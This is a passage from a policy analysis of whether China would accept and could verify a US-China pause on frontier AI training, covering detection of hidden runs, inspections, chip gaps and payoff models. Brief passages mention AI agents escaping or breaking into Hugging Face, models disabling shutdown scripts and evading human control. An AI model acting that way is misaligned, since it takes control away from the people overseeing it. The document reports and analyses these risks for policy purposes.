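| 10²⁶ FLOP, Ascend 950 | 100,000 | 33 | 150 MW |
| 10²⁶ FLOP, Ascend 950 at 25% utilisation | 100,000 | 46 | 150 MW |
| 10²⁶ FLOP, example chip, smaller site | 10,000 | 413 | 10 MW |
| 10²⁴ FLOP, example chip | 1,000 | 41 | 1 MW |

A satellite would very likely spot a 100 MW site, though its owner could say it was serving customers. The 10 MW site is at the edge of what satellites can reliably find, but the run would take more than a year, which gives informants and inspectors more time to discover it. The last row is the most worrying because, under MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, a forbidden run would fit into a building that looks like a supermarket from above and would finish in six weeks.

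China's energy review records could help most with these small sites. Under rules revised in 2023, planning authorities review the energy use of most new projects that will consume at least 5 million kilowatt-hours (kWh) a year. The 100 MW site would use that much in about two days. Even the 1 MW site would use 8.8 million kWh a year, so a new one should have a file in a provincial or local office. Beijing could therefore compile a better list of candidate buildings than satellites could provide. The list would be incomplete, because a company could rent space in a data centre that already had its approval, and a military site might not go through the ordinary review.

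The grid company's meters would record about 99 million kWh for the example chips during the run. An inspector could use that figure and the type of chip to work out the most computing the site could have done. The meters wouldn't show whether the chips had trained one large model or answered millions of questions. The CAC might learn about the model months later, if the company applied to release it publicly. None of the records that Chinese companies must routinely file would show that a run of 10²⁶ FLOP had taken place.

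Sensors at the data centre could narrow this down, but if they could account for the site's work only to within 5%, the unexplained computing could reach 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP over a year. That is less than half of the limit in this example but 44 times MIRI's limit. The agreement would also have to specify the precision of the arithmetic. The Ascend 950 probably runs about half as fast with 16-bit numbers as with 8-bit ones, so a company that falsely claimed to use 16-bit numbers could do about twice as much computing as it declared.

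### Would outsiders believe the data?

China's air pollution data show how official figures can go wrong and how Beijing can fix them. Local officials had an interest in reporting clean air, and in 2017 a court jailed several in Xi'an who had stuffed cotton into monitoring equipment. The economist Michael Greenstone and colleagues found that recorded levels of one major pollutant rose by about a third when the central government replaced local reporting with automatic monitors. Local governments also want to attract AI companies for growth and prestige, so Beijing would need to monitor data centres automatically too, rather than rely on local reports.

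In that case Beijing wanted the truth, but if the leadership decided to break a pause, no Chinese regulator could expose it. The head of the CAC is also a deputy head of the Party's propaganda department, according to Asia Society, and the other agencies also answer to the Party. State-supplied data is therefore fairly good protection against a company that cheats without Beijing's knowledge, but poor protection if Beijing is the one cheating.

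A detailed Chinese declaration would still be worth having, because it would give foreign intelligence agencies hundreds of specific claims to check, and one false entry would be easier to act on than a vague suspicion. American declarations would need checking too, since Chinese officials have no more reason to trust the Department of Commerce than American officials have to trust China's declarations.

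China has accepted foreign inspectors in a sensitive industry before. It was an original member of the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, declared its former production sites and has since received several hundred inspections, many of them at commercial chemical plants. Despite these inspections, American reports still question whether some Chinese research on toxins complies with the convention. Members can also demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site at short notice, which is the kind of visit that would matter most in a pause. No member has ever demanded one, so nobody knows how China would respond.

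China has been less open about its nuclear weapons. It doesn't publish the size of its arsenal, which the Pentagon puts at more than 600 warheads, and it has refused to join arms reduction talks with the United States and Russia while their arsenals are so much larger. In July 2024 it suspended nuclear arms control talks with Washington in protest at US arms sales to Taiwan. In 2021 American researchers using commercial satellite images found that China was building more than 200 missile silos in its western deserts, which Beijing had not announced. China lets international inspectors into some civilian nuclear facilities, but not military ones.

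China had less to lose from chemical weapons inspections than from nuclear ones. It had given up chemical weapons, so inspectors had few secrets to find, and the Chemical Weapons Convention also obliges Japan to clear up the weapons it abandoned in China during the Second World War. With nuclear weapons, China has relied on secrecy to protect a smaller force. AI chips are closer to the nuclear case, because an honest inventory would show Washington how well its export controls were working and where to tighten them. China would probably want some assurance about the controls before it handed over an inventory.

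In 2025, China showed how it might react to checks built into foreign chips. On 31 July, the CAC summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. The CAC cited calls by American lawmakers for exported chips to carry location tracking, and claims that Nvidia already had the technology to track chips and shut them down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors or kill switches.

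The CAC's motives were probably mixed. Washington had agreed two weeks earlier to let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, and suspicion of the chip helped Huawei. But the worry was reasonable. Location checks are among the methods that Avellar and Grunewald recommend for enforcing export controls, and a country subject to those controls will naturally see the checks as surveillance. American officials would be very unlikely to install Huawei chips that reported their location to Shenzhen. The episode is good evidence that China would reject checks that the United States designs and controls, but weak evidence of how it would respond to devices that the two countries build together.

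Some Chinese experts are already working with Western researchers on joint verification. Their paper *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026) discusses verification through oversight, technical proof and infrastructure, and proposes research that both countries could trust. It also says that finding practical arrangements will require testing and discussions with the authorities. The Chinese government hasn't adopted the paper's ideas.

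### Recognising each other's test results

Mutual recognition of evaluation results, which Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Laboratory suggested, would be a more modest start. The United States would accept a Chinese institute's finding that a model couldn't help a novice make a biological weapon, for example, and China would accept American findings.

For this to work, both countries would first have to agree to use comparable tests, try equally hard to get round a model's refusals and confirm that the model in use was the one that had passed. CAICT usually publishes results without naming the models, and it would have to name them at least in what it sent to the Americans. The two countries would also have to decide which institutions would recognise each other, since CAISI is a government agency and CnAISDA is a network. Asia Society adds that when Chinese researchers ask for access to the models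 under evaluation, Washington tends to interpret this as a request for American technology.

The Carnegie Endowment proposes the easier step of sharing methods of testing for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to discover new pathogens or evade human control. Matt Sheehan made a similar case at a Brookings Institution event in October. According to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), he said that technical exchanges, for example on how to test models that detect they are being evaluated, could improve safety without requiring binding restraint from either side. At the same event, James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, said arms control was not the right framework for now. He thought the two countries saw the risks too differently and lacked the necessary data.

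Open-weight models offer an easy way to find out whether the two countries could recognize each other's test results. CAISI and a Chinese laboratory could each download and test the same model, keeping their results private until both had finished, and then compare scores. Neither would have to reveal a secret model. If their scores agreed on ten models in a row, each would have some reason to believe the other's report on a model that it couldn't download. If the scores differed, both sides would learn something about their testing methods before a treaty depended on them.

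Recognising foreign test results would help verify only what models can do, and only for models that developers submit. It wouldn't help locate chips. A government could also recognise every foreign test result and keep racing to build more capable AI, so China's agreement to recognise them would be weak evidence that it is willing to stop.

A trial at one working data centre in each country would be more informative. Chinese and American engineers could jointly install taps and power sensors at a civilian site that served only open-weight models, then have a team from each side try to carry out a training run undetected. The trial would put little secret information at risk and would show whether the equipment worked on Huawei's chips. It would also require Beijing to let foreign inspectors into a Chinese AI data centre, which it is not publicly known to have done.

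## Would China gain from a pause it could trust?

If inspectors could reliably tell whether either country was breaking a pause, China would have less reason to fear secret American training, but it might still prefer to race. Its choice would depend on what a pause offered and how it expected the race to end without one, and both depend heavily on chips.

### The compute gap

Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest AI data centres. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) of Epoch AI estimate that it has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. They measured the cooling equipment in satellite images to calculate how much power the buildings could use, and estimated from Huawei's sales which chips were inside. They estimate that the campus has about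 113,000 chips, with the combined speed of 81,000 Nvidia H100s. The 90% range is 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, or roughly 3% to 12% of Colossus 2's capacity.

At 35% utilisation, Horinger would need about 41 days for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Colossus 2 would need about three.

The overall gap between the two countries is smaller than the gap between these two sites. Parrack (2026) puts the American advantage in AI computing power at about nine to one in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution puts it at roughly seven to one in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*.

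Chinese factories are unlikely to close the gap soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce the equivalent of 880,000 H100s in 2026 and Nvidia 23 million. The main shortage is of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor. Huawei has relied on stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory, and Epoch expects the stockpile to run out this year. If Huawei has only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that Huawei has shelved plans to sell its AI chips abroad because it can't meet demand at home.

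Foreign chips fill part of the gap. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total computing power. The true figure could be from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The United States also began to allow limited sales of Nvidia's H200 in January 2026. Fudan University reports that by May it had approved around ten Chinese buyers for up to 75,000 chips each. The H200 does arithmetic at about the same speed as the H100, so one buyer's allowance would nearly equal Horinger's computing power. But Nvidia had not delivered any by late May. The American rules give the US government a share of the revenue and require the chips to pass through the United States for testing, which made Chinese officials worry about tampering.

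### Catching up or staying behind

Even if China kept to a pause, it could gain on the United States, depending on where the pause stops each side. NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank, argues that "slowing everyone else down, while China tries to speed up, is its net advantage." That describes a China that cheats or never joins, and working verification would expose either.

If the agreement capped models at a level American companies had already reached, those companies would have to stop immediately, while Chinese companies could continue for about six months until they caught up. An equal cap on training compute would also constrain the leader more. With a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP per run, a run on Colossus 2 would reach the cap in three days and a run on Horinger in six weeks.

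A pause from 2027 to 2030 would also let China avoid racing in years when it would be especially likely to lose. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030.

The opposing argument is that a pause would make China's inferiority permanent, or at least official. If both sides stopped where they were, American companies would keep their lead. Even if China's models caught up, the United States could run about nine times as many copies in its economy and armed forces, according to Parrack's figures. The chip gap might also widen, because Nvidia would presumably keep making chips during the pause.

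Tong Zhao, an arms control specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, says in *MAD problem* that Chinese strategists are generally sceptical of agreements with a technologically superior party. The "unequal treaties" that foreign powers imposed on China in the 19th century have made officials wary of deals that could lock the country into second-tier status. Some Chinese experts go much further and believe that Americans who want to slow AI and Americans who don't are both trying to contain China, according to *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026), the Russian state outlet Sputnik's summary of a *Global Times* article. The United States could do nothing to disprove this view, since its holders would take either slowing down or speeding up as evidence for it.

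Zhao's point is more serious, but Zhao compares a pause with equality, which China wouldn't get by refusing to pause. It would instead be racing with about an eighth of its rival's computing power, so a fixed gap of six months may be better for China than a growing one.

Chinese state media and commentators said in July that the United States wanted AI talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, according to Asia Times (2026). If Chinese leaders believe this, they would expect to gain more from a race than Epoch's figures suggest.

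Fear of losing control of AI could also make a pause attractive to Beijing. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) argues that a rogue AI could cause chaos in China and threaten the Communist Party's rule. It also argues that the Party probably worries more about a reckless American lab than about China's own companies.

If the danger comes from American laboratories, China has a strong reason to want an American pause but a weaker reason to join one, because it would be safer once those laboratories stopped, whether or not Chinese ones did too. But the United States would almost certainly refuse to stop alone, so China would have to pause too to get that safety. As Chinese models approach the frontier, China's own laboratories also become a larger part of the danger.

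### How the two designs change the payoffs

In the assurance game, a mutual pause was worth 3 to each side, racing alone 2, mutual racing 1 and pausing alone 0. If the mutual pause is instead worth *m*, then without detection, pausing has a higher expected value than racing when the chance that the other side pauses is more than 1/(*m* − 1).

Verification lowers that threshold. Suppose inspectors discover cheating after three months, both sides then race permanently, and each month counts for 90% as much as the one before. The first three months carry 27% of the total weight (1 − 0.9³), so the gain from cheating and the harm it does both fall to 27% of their former size. The required confidence falls to 0.27/(*m* − 1).

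The values of *m* below are illustrative. They assume that each country prefers the design that improves its relative position.

| Design of the pause | Country | Value of a mutual pause | Confidence needed without detection | Confidence needed if detection takes three months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap at a level that American models have reached | China | 3.5 | 40% | 11% |
| Cap at a level that American models have reached | United States | 2.5 | 67% | 18% |
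| Both stop where they are | China | 2 | 100% | 27% |
| Both stop where they are | United States | 3.5 | 40% | 11% |

If violations could not be detected, China would have to be certain that the United States would comply before it agreed to stop where it was. Even a fairly suspicious China could accept either design if violations would be detected in three months.

If Beijing disliked second-tier status enough to value a mutual pause at only 1.5, it would need to be 54% confident. If it also expected to lose a race badly, and so valued mutual racing at 0.5 instead of 1, it would need to be only 19% confident. China's estimate of how it would fare in a race therefore matters as much as its dislike of second-tier status.

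The same calculation helps to interpret American statements. In September Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Evidence about China's likely behaviour could change that view. In April he had told *The Wall Street Journal* that if America didn't win in AI, "then it's game over". That remark concerns the value of winning, and it suggests that racing alone might be worth 4 to the United States. With detection in three months and a mutual pause again worth 3, the United States would still do better to pause if it was at least 19% confident that China would pause too.

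Parrack thinks the United States can risk slowing down because its main advantage is computing power, while its research lead is only a few months. A leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart. Parrack estimates that this would make its research about 1.9 times as fast if the two were equally capable. If China cheated, the United States could use this advantage to recover, much as the sea gave Britain time to respond in Jervis's example.

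If five American companies shared the national total of computing power equally, each would still have nearly twice as much as all of China. This weakens an objection Parrack considers, that China might pool its computing power while American companies kept theirs separate. A harder problem is that Parrack's proposal slows research and lets companies keep deploying AI, while a full halt would take away the research advantage for as long as it lasted.

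China has less room for error in detecting cheating. If China started six months behind, a secret three-month sprint would probably not bring it to the American frontier, whereas an American sprint would extend an existing lead. The United States could also cheat faster. Monthly inspections would probably catch a 41-day run at Horinger but could miss a three-day run at Colossus 2. China could reasonably ask for continuous monitoring at the largest American sites, even if monthly visits were enough at its own.

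Both governments would need far more confidence if three months of cheating could decide the contest.

### Would Beijing ask for chips?

Beijing would very probably ask for relief from chip controls. Its team raised the controls in Geneva, and Fudan University calls chips the most "readily verifiable test" of both sides' sincerity in AI talks. A cap on training would make chip controls harder to leave out of negotiations, because both limit how much computing a Chinese developer can do.

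The terms of any chip offer would matter to China, however. The Fudan researchers think China is unlikely to accept "conditional approval" in place of fair market access. Chinese companies supplied over 41% of the AI accelerators shipped in the country in 2025, and Beijing wants that share to grow. It would probably value a lasting change in the rules more than a large delivery of chips.

Domino Theory describes how experts disagreed over this in May. Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations suggested loosening controls in return for a safety pact, arguing that they were "an act of aggression" and had not stopped China from building powerful AI. McGuire, also at the Council, took the opposite side. Bessent also thought the American lead made the talks possible. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA Group warned that publicly attributing Chinese progress to theft and the use of loopholes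 would make technical dialogue harder.

Restricting China's access to chips can make it either more or less willing to pause. With fewer chips, China can expect to gain less from a race, which makes a pause look better. But a chip shortage also makes it worse to stop in second place, and each new restriction gives Beijing another reason to doubt American promises. This pressure is therefore most likely to encourage restraint if China believes it will ease once China complies.

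Relief from chip export controls, however, would make cheating easier. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, if the United States exported three million H200s in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. That would be far too much to give China in exchange for only a promise. The United States could instead sell chips in batches to data centres that inspectors could visit, and withhold the next batch if the inspectors found a violation.

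The United States could also offer an amnesty by promising not to punish the owners of any chips that China declared. An honest Chinese inventory would include smuggled chips, so Beijing would have to admit to holding hundreds of thousands of processors that Washington had tried to keep out. The amnesty would reward past smuggling, but the chips are already in China.

*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a July Brookings Institution commentary by MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), recommended keeping export controls out of the safety talks. This makes sense for exchanges about testing, where neither side needs compensation, but it would be hard to sustain once the talks turned to a compute cap. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, Rhodium Group describes Washington as choosing between bargaining with China over technology controls and enforcing them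 robustly, but considers a middle path more likely than either. For a pause, that could mean Washington applies enough pressure to keep Beijing suspicious without clearly offering to end that pressure.

### Five agreements, from easy to hard

The table starts with the agreement that would demand least of China.

| Agreement | What China would give up | Chinese practice that already supports it | Main obstacle |
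|---|---|---|---|
| Incident notification | Some secrecy about its failures | The channel agreed in September; TC260's guidelines for grading incidents | Each government decides what to report |
| Parallel staged releases | A few weeks of openness and publicity | Delays and conditions at Z.ai, DeepSeek and MiniMax | Companies set their own conditions |
| Shared test thresholds | Sole control over what counts as dangerous | The Shanghai laboratory's red lines; TC260's call to study common criteria | No agreed definition of loss of control |
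| Cap on training compute | Larger models, and secrecy about its chips | Energy reviews of new data centres | No rule limits or reports training compute |
| Full halt | All frontier development for a time | The state's power to give companies orders | The leadership has shown no interest |

Notification has the widest support. The Center for American Progress proposed an "AI red phone", and *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) suggested starting with designated emergency contacts in the relevant agencies. Xiao, who works at Tsinghua University, pointed out that companies and universities hold much of the knowledge about frontier models, while governments have the authority to manage a crisis. A hotline would therefore help little if the laboratory an agent escaped from took a week to tell its own government. Xiao also advised against new sanctions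 just before talks, and acknowledged that Beijing had not published a clear agenda of its own.

Staged release suits the approach that MacCarthy and Schonander recommend, in which each country shares what it has learned and acts for its own reasons. They offer the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons as a model, because neither side's restraint depended on the other's. Something similar already happens with releases in both countries, as Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 and the US government has restricted access to Anthropic's Mythos. Each country benefits from its own caution, because Chinese banks and hospitals also suffer if criminals get a new hacking tool. But a pause can't work this way, because a country falls behind if it stops training while its rival continues.

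The United States and China would have to negotiate shared thresholds. The Center for American Progress wants the two governments to define a "genuine security threat" that would oblige them to slow down. It took the phrase from a post in which CCTV asked that such threats be distinguished from mere technological competition. CCTV also asked the United States to show that its rules bind its own companies. The Center considers that condition mostly met, citing state investigations of OpenAI and federal restrictions on American releases. That assessment is generous, because the federal framework is secret and the independent audits required by an Illinois law don't begin until 2028.

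Participants in long-running talks between Brookings and Tsinghua compiled a glossary but could not agree on the meaning of "loss of control", according to News Times' *Will Trump and Xi try to slow the AI arms race* (2026). Kevin Allison raises a similar objection in *AI Safety* (Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues, 2026), a collection of comments by fellows of the Center for European Policy Analysis. He says that the two sides define risk differently and that Beijing cares above all about protecting the Party. But another contributor, Emily Otto, sees common ground in the problem of controlling AI, and the Party has its own reasons to fear a rogue model. The governments could also agree on a test instead of a definition, for example that no developer may release a model that disables its shutdown script in more than 1% of trials.

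A compute cap would be the first agreement on the list to limit what China could build. NIPP objects that the arms-control approach of counting and capping doesn't suit a general-purpose technology whose inputs include compute, factories, talent and energy. The objection is partly right, because better algorithms would let developers do more under the same cap, so the parties would have to lower it from time to time. But inspectors can at least count compute.

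GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* also treats a compute threshold as a practical tool, alongside testing and incident reports, and notes that states usually begin with narrow steps. Requiring tests above a threshold is much less demanding than forbidding training runs above it, so China might accept a testing requirement years before it accepted a ban. A full halt would have to cover post-training as well.

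Experts mostly expected the September summit to get no further than the first few items on the list. Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Xi-Trump AI Deal*, thought a sweeping slowdown unlikely but saw an opening for narrower cooperation. Forlini (2026), in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*, reported the same doubts about a slowdown. Allison expected at best a working group, a hotline or a framework for future talks. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) also cautioned against counting the two leaders out.

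They were right about the summit. But it was one meeting between two leaders who weren't seeking a slowdown, so the forecasts are weak evidence of what either country would do after a serious accident. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* also expected little, but argued that the two governments should build channels now for when the risks become harder to ignore. This is a good argument for the easier agreements, which would give officials contacts and tests to use in a crisis. It doesn't show that these agreements would lead to harder ones, since governments could share a hotline for decades without ever agreeing to a cap.

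### What other countries add

A pause between only the United States and China would miss some of the computing that Chinese companies do abroad. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that these companies can legally rent Nvidia chips in other countries, and that in August a US agency was mapping how they do it. If a pause covered only data centres in China, a company could move a forbidden training run abroad. The rules would have to apply to developers as well as data centres, and the host country would have to let inspectors in.

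Other countries could also help count chips. Huawei's leading chip of 2025 contained processors made in Taiwan and memory made in South Korea, so records from those suppliers would help inspectors check a Chinese declaration without relying on Beijing. China would object to any arrangement that treated Taiwan as a state, so the parties might have to deal directly with the manufacturers.

A pause would at first restrict developers outside the US and China less, because most are further behind. During a long pause they could reach the cap and, without an agreement that covered them, pass it. The US and China would then share an interest in restraining everyone else. García Herrero (2026), in *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*, complains that the rest of the world, including Europe, isn't part of the conversation. Countries with no say in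 the cap would have little reason to respect it, and those short of computing power would want something in return, such as access to the best permitted models. Each extra member would also make it harder to agree on whether someone had cheated.

Released open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw, would also affect competition between the members. Data centres full of American chips serve Chinese models to customers (Bresnick 2026, *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*). Under a cap at the present American level, free Chinese models could match the best paid ones within about six months. That would benefit China commercially and give American companies a strong reason to lobby against the cap.

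Existing open models can also be useful in an emergency. According to Xiao, one of Z.ai's open models helped contain the OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face.
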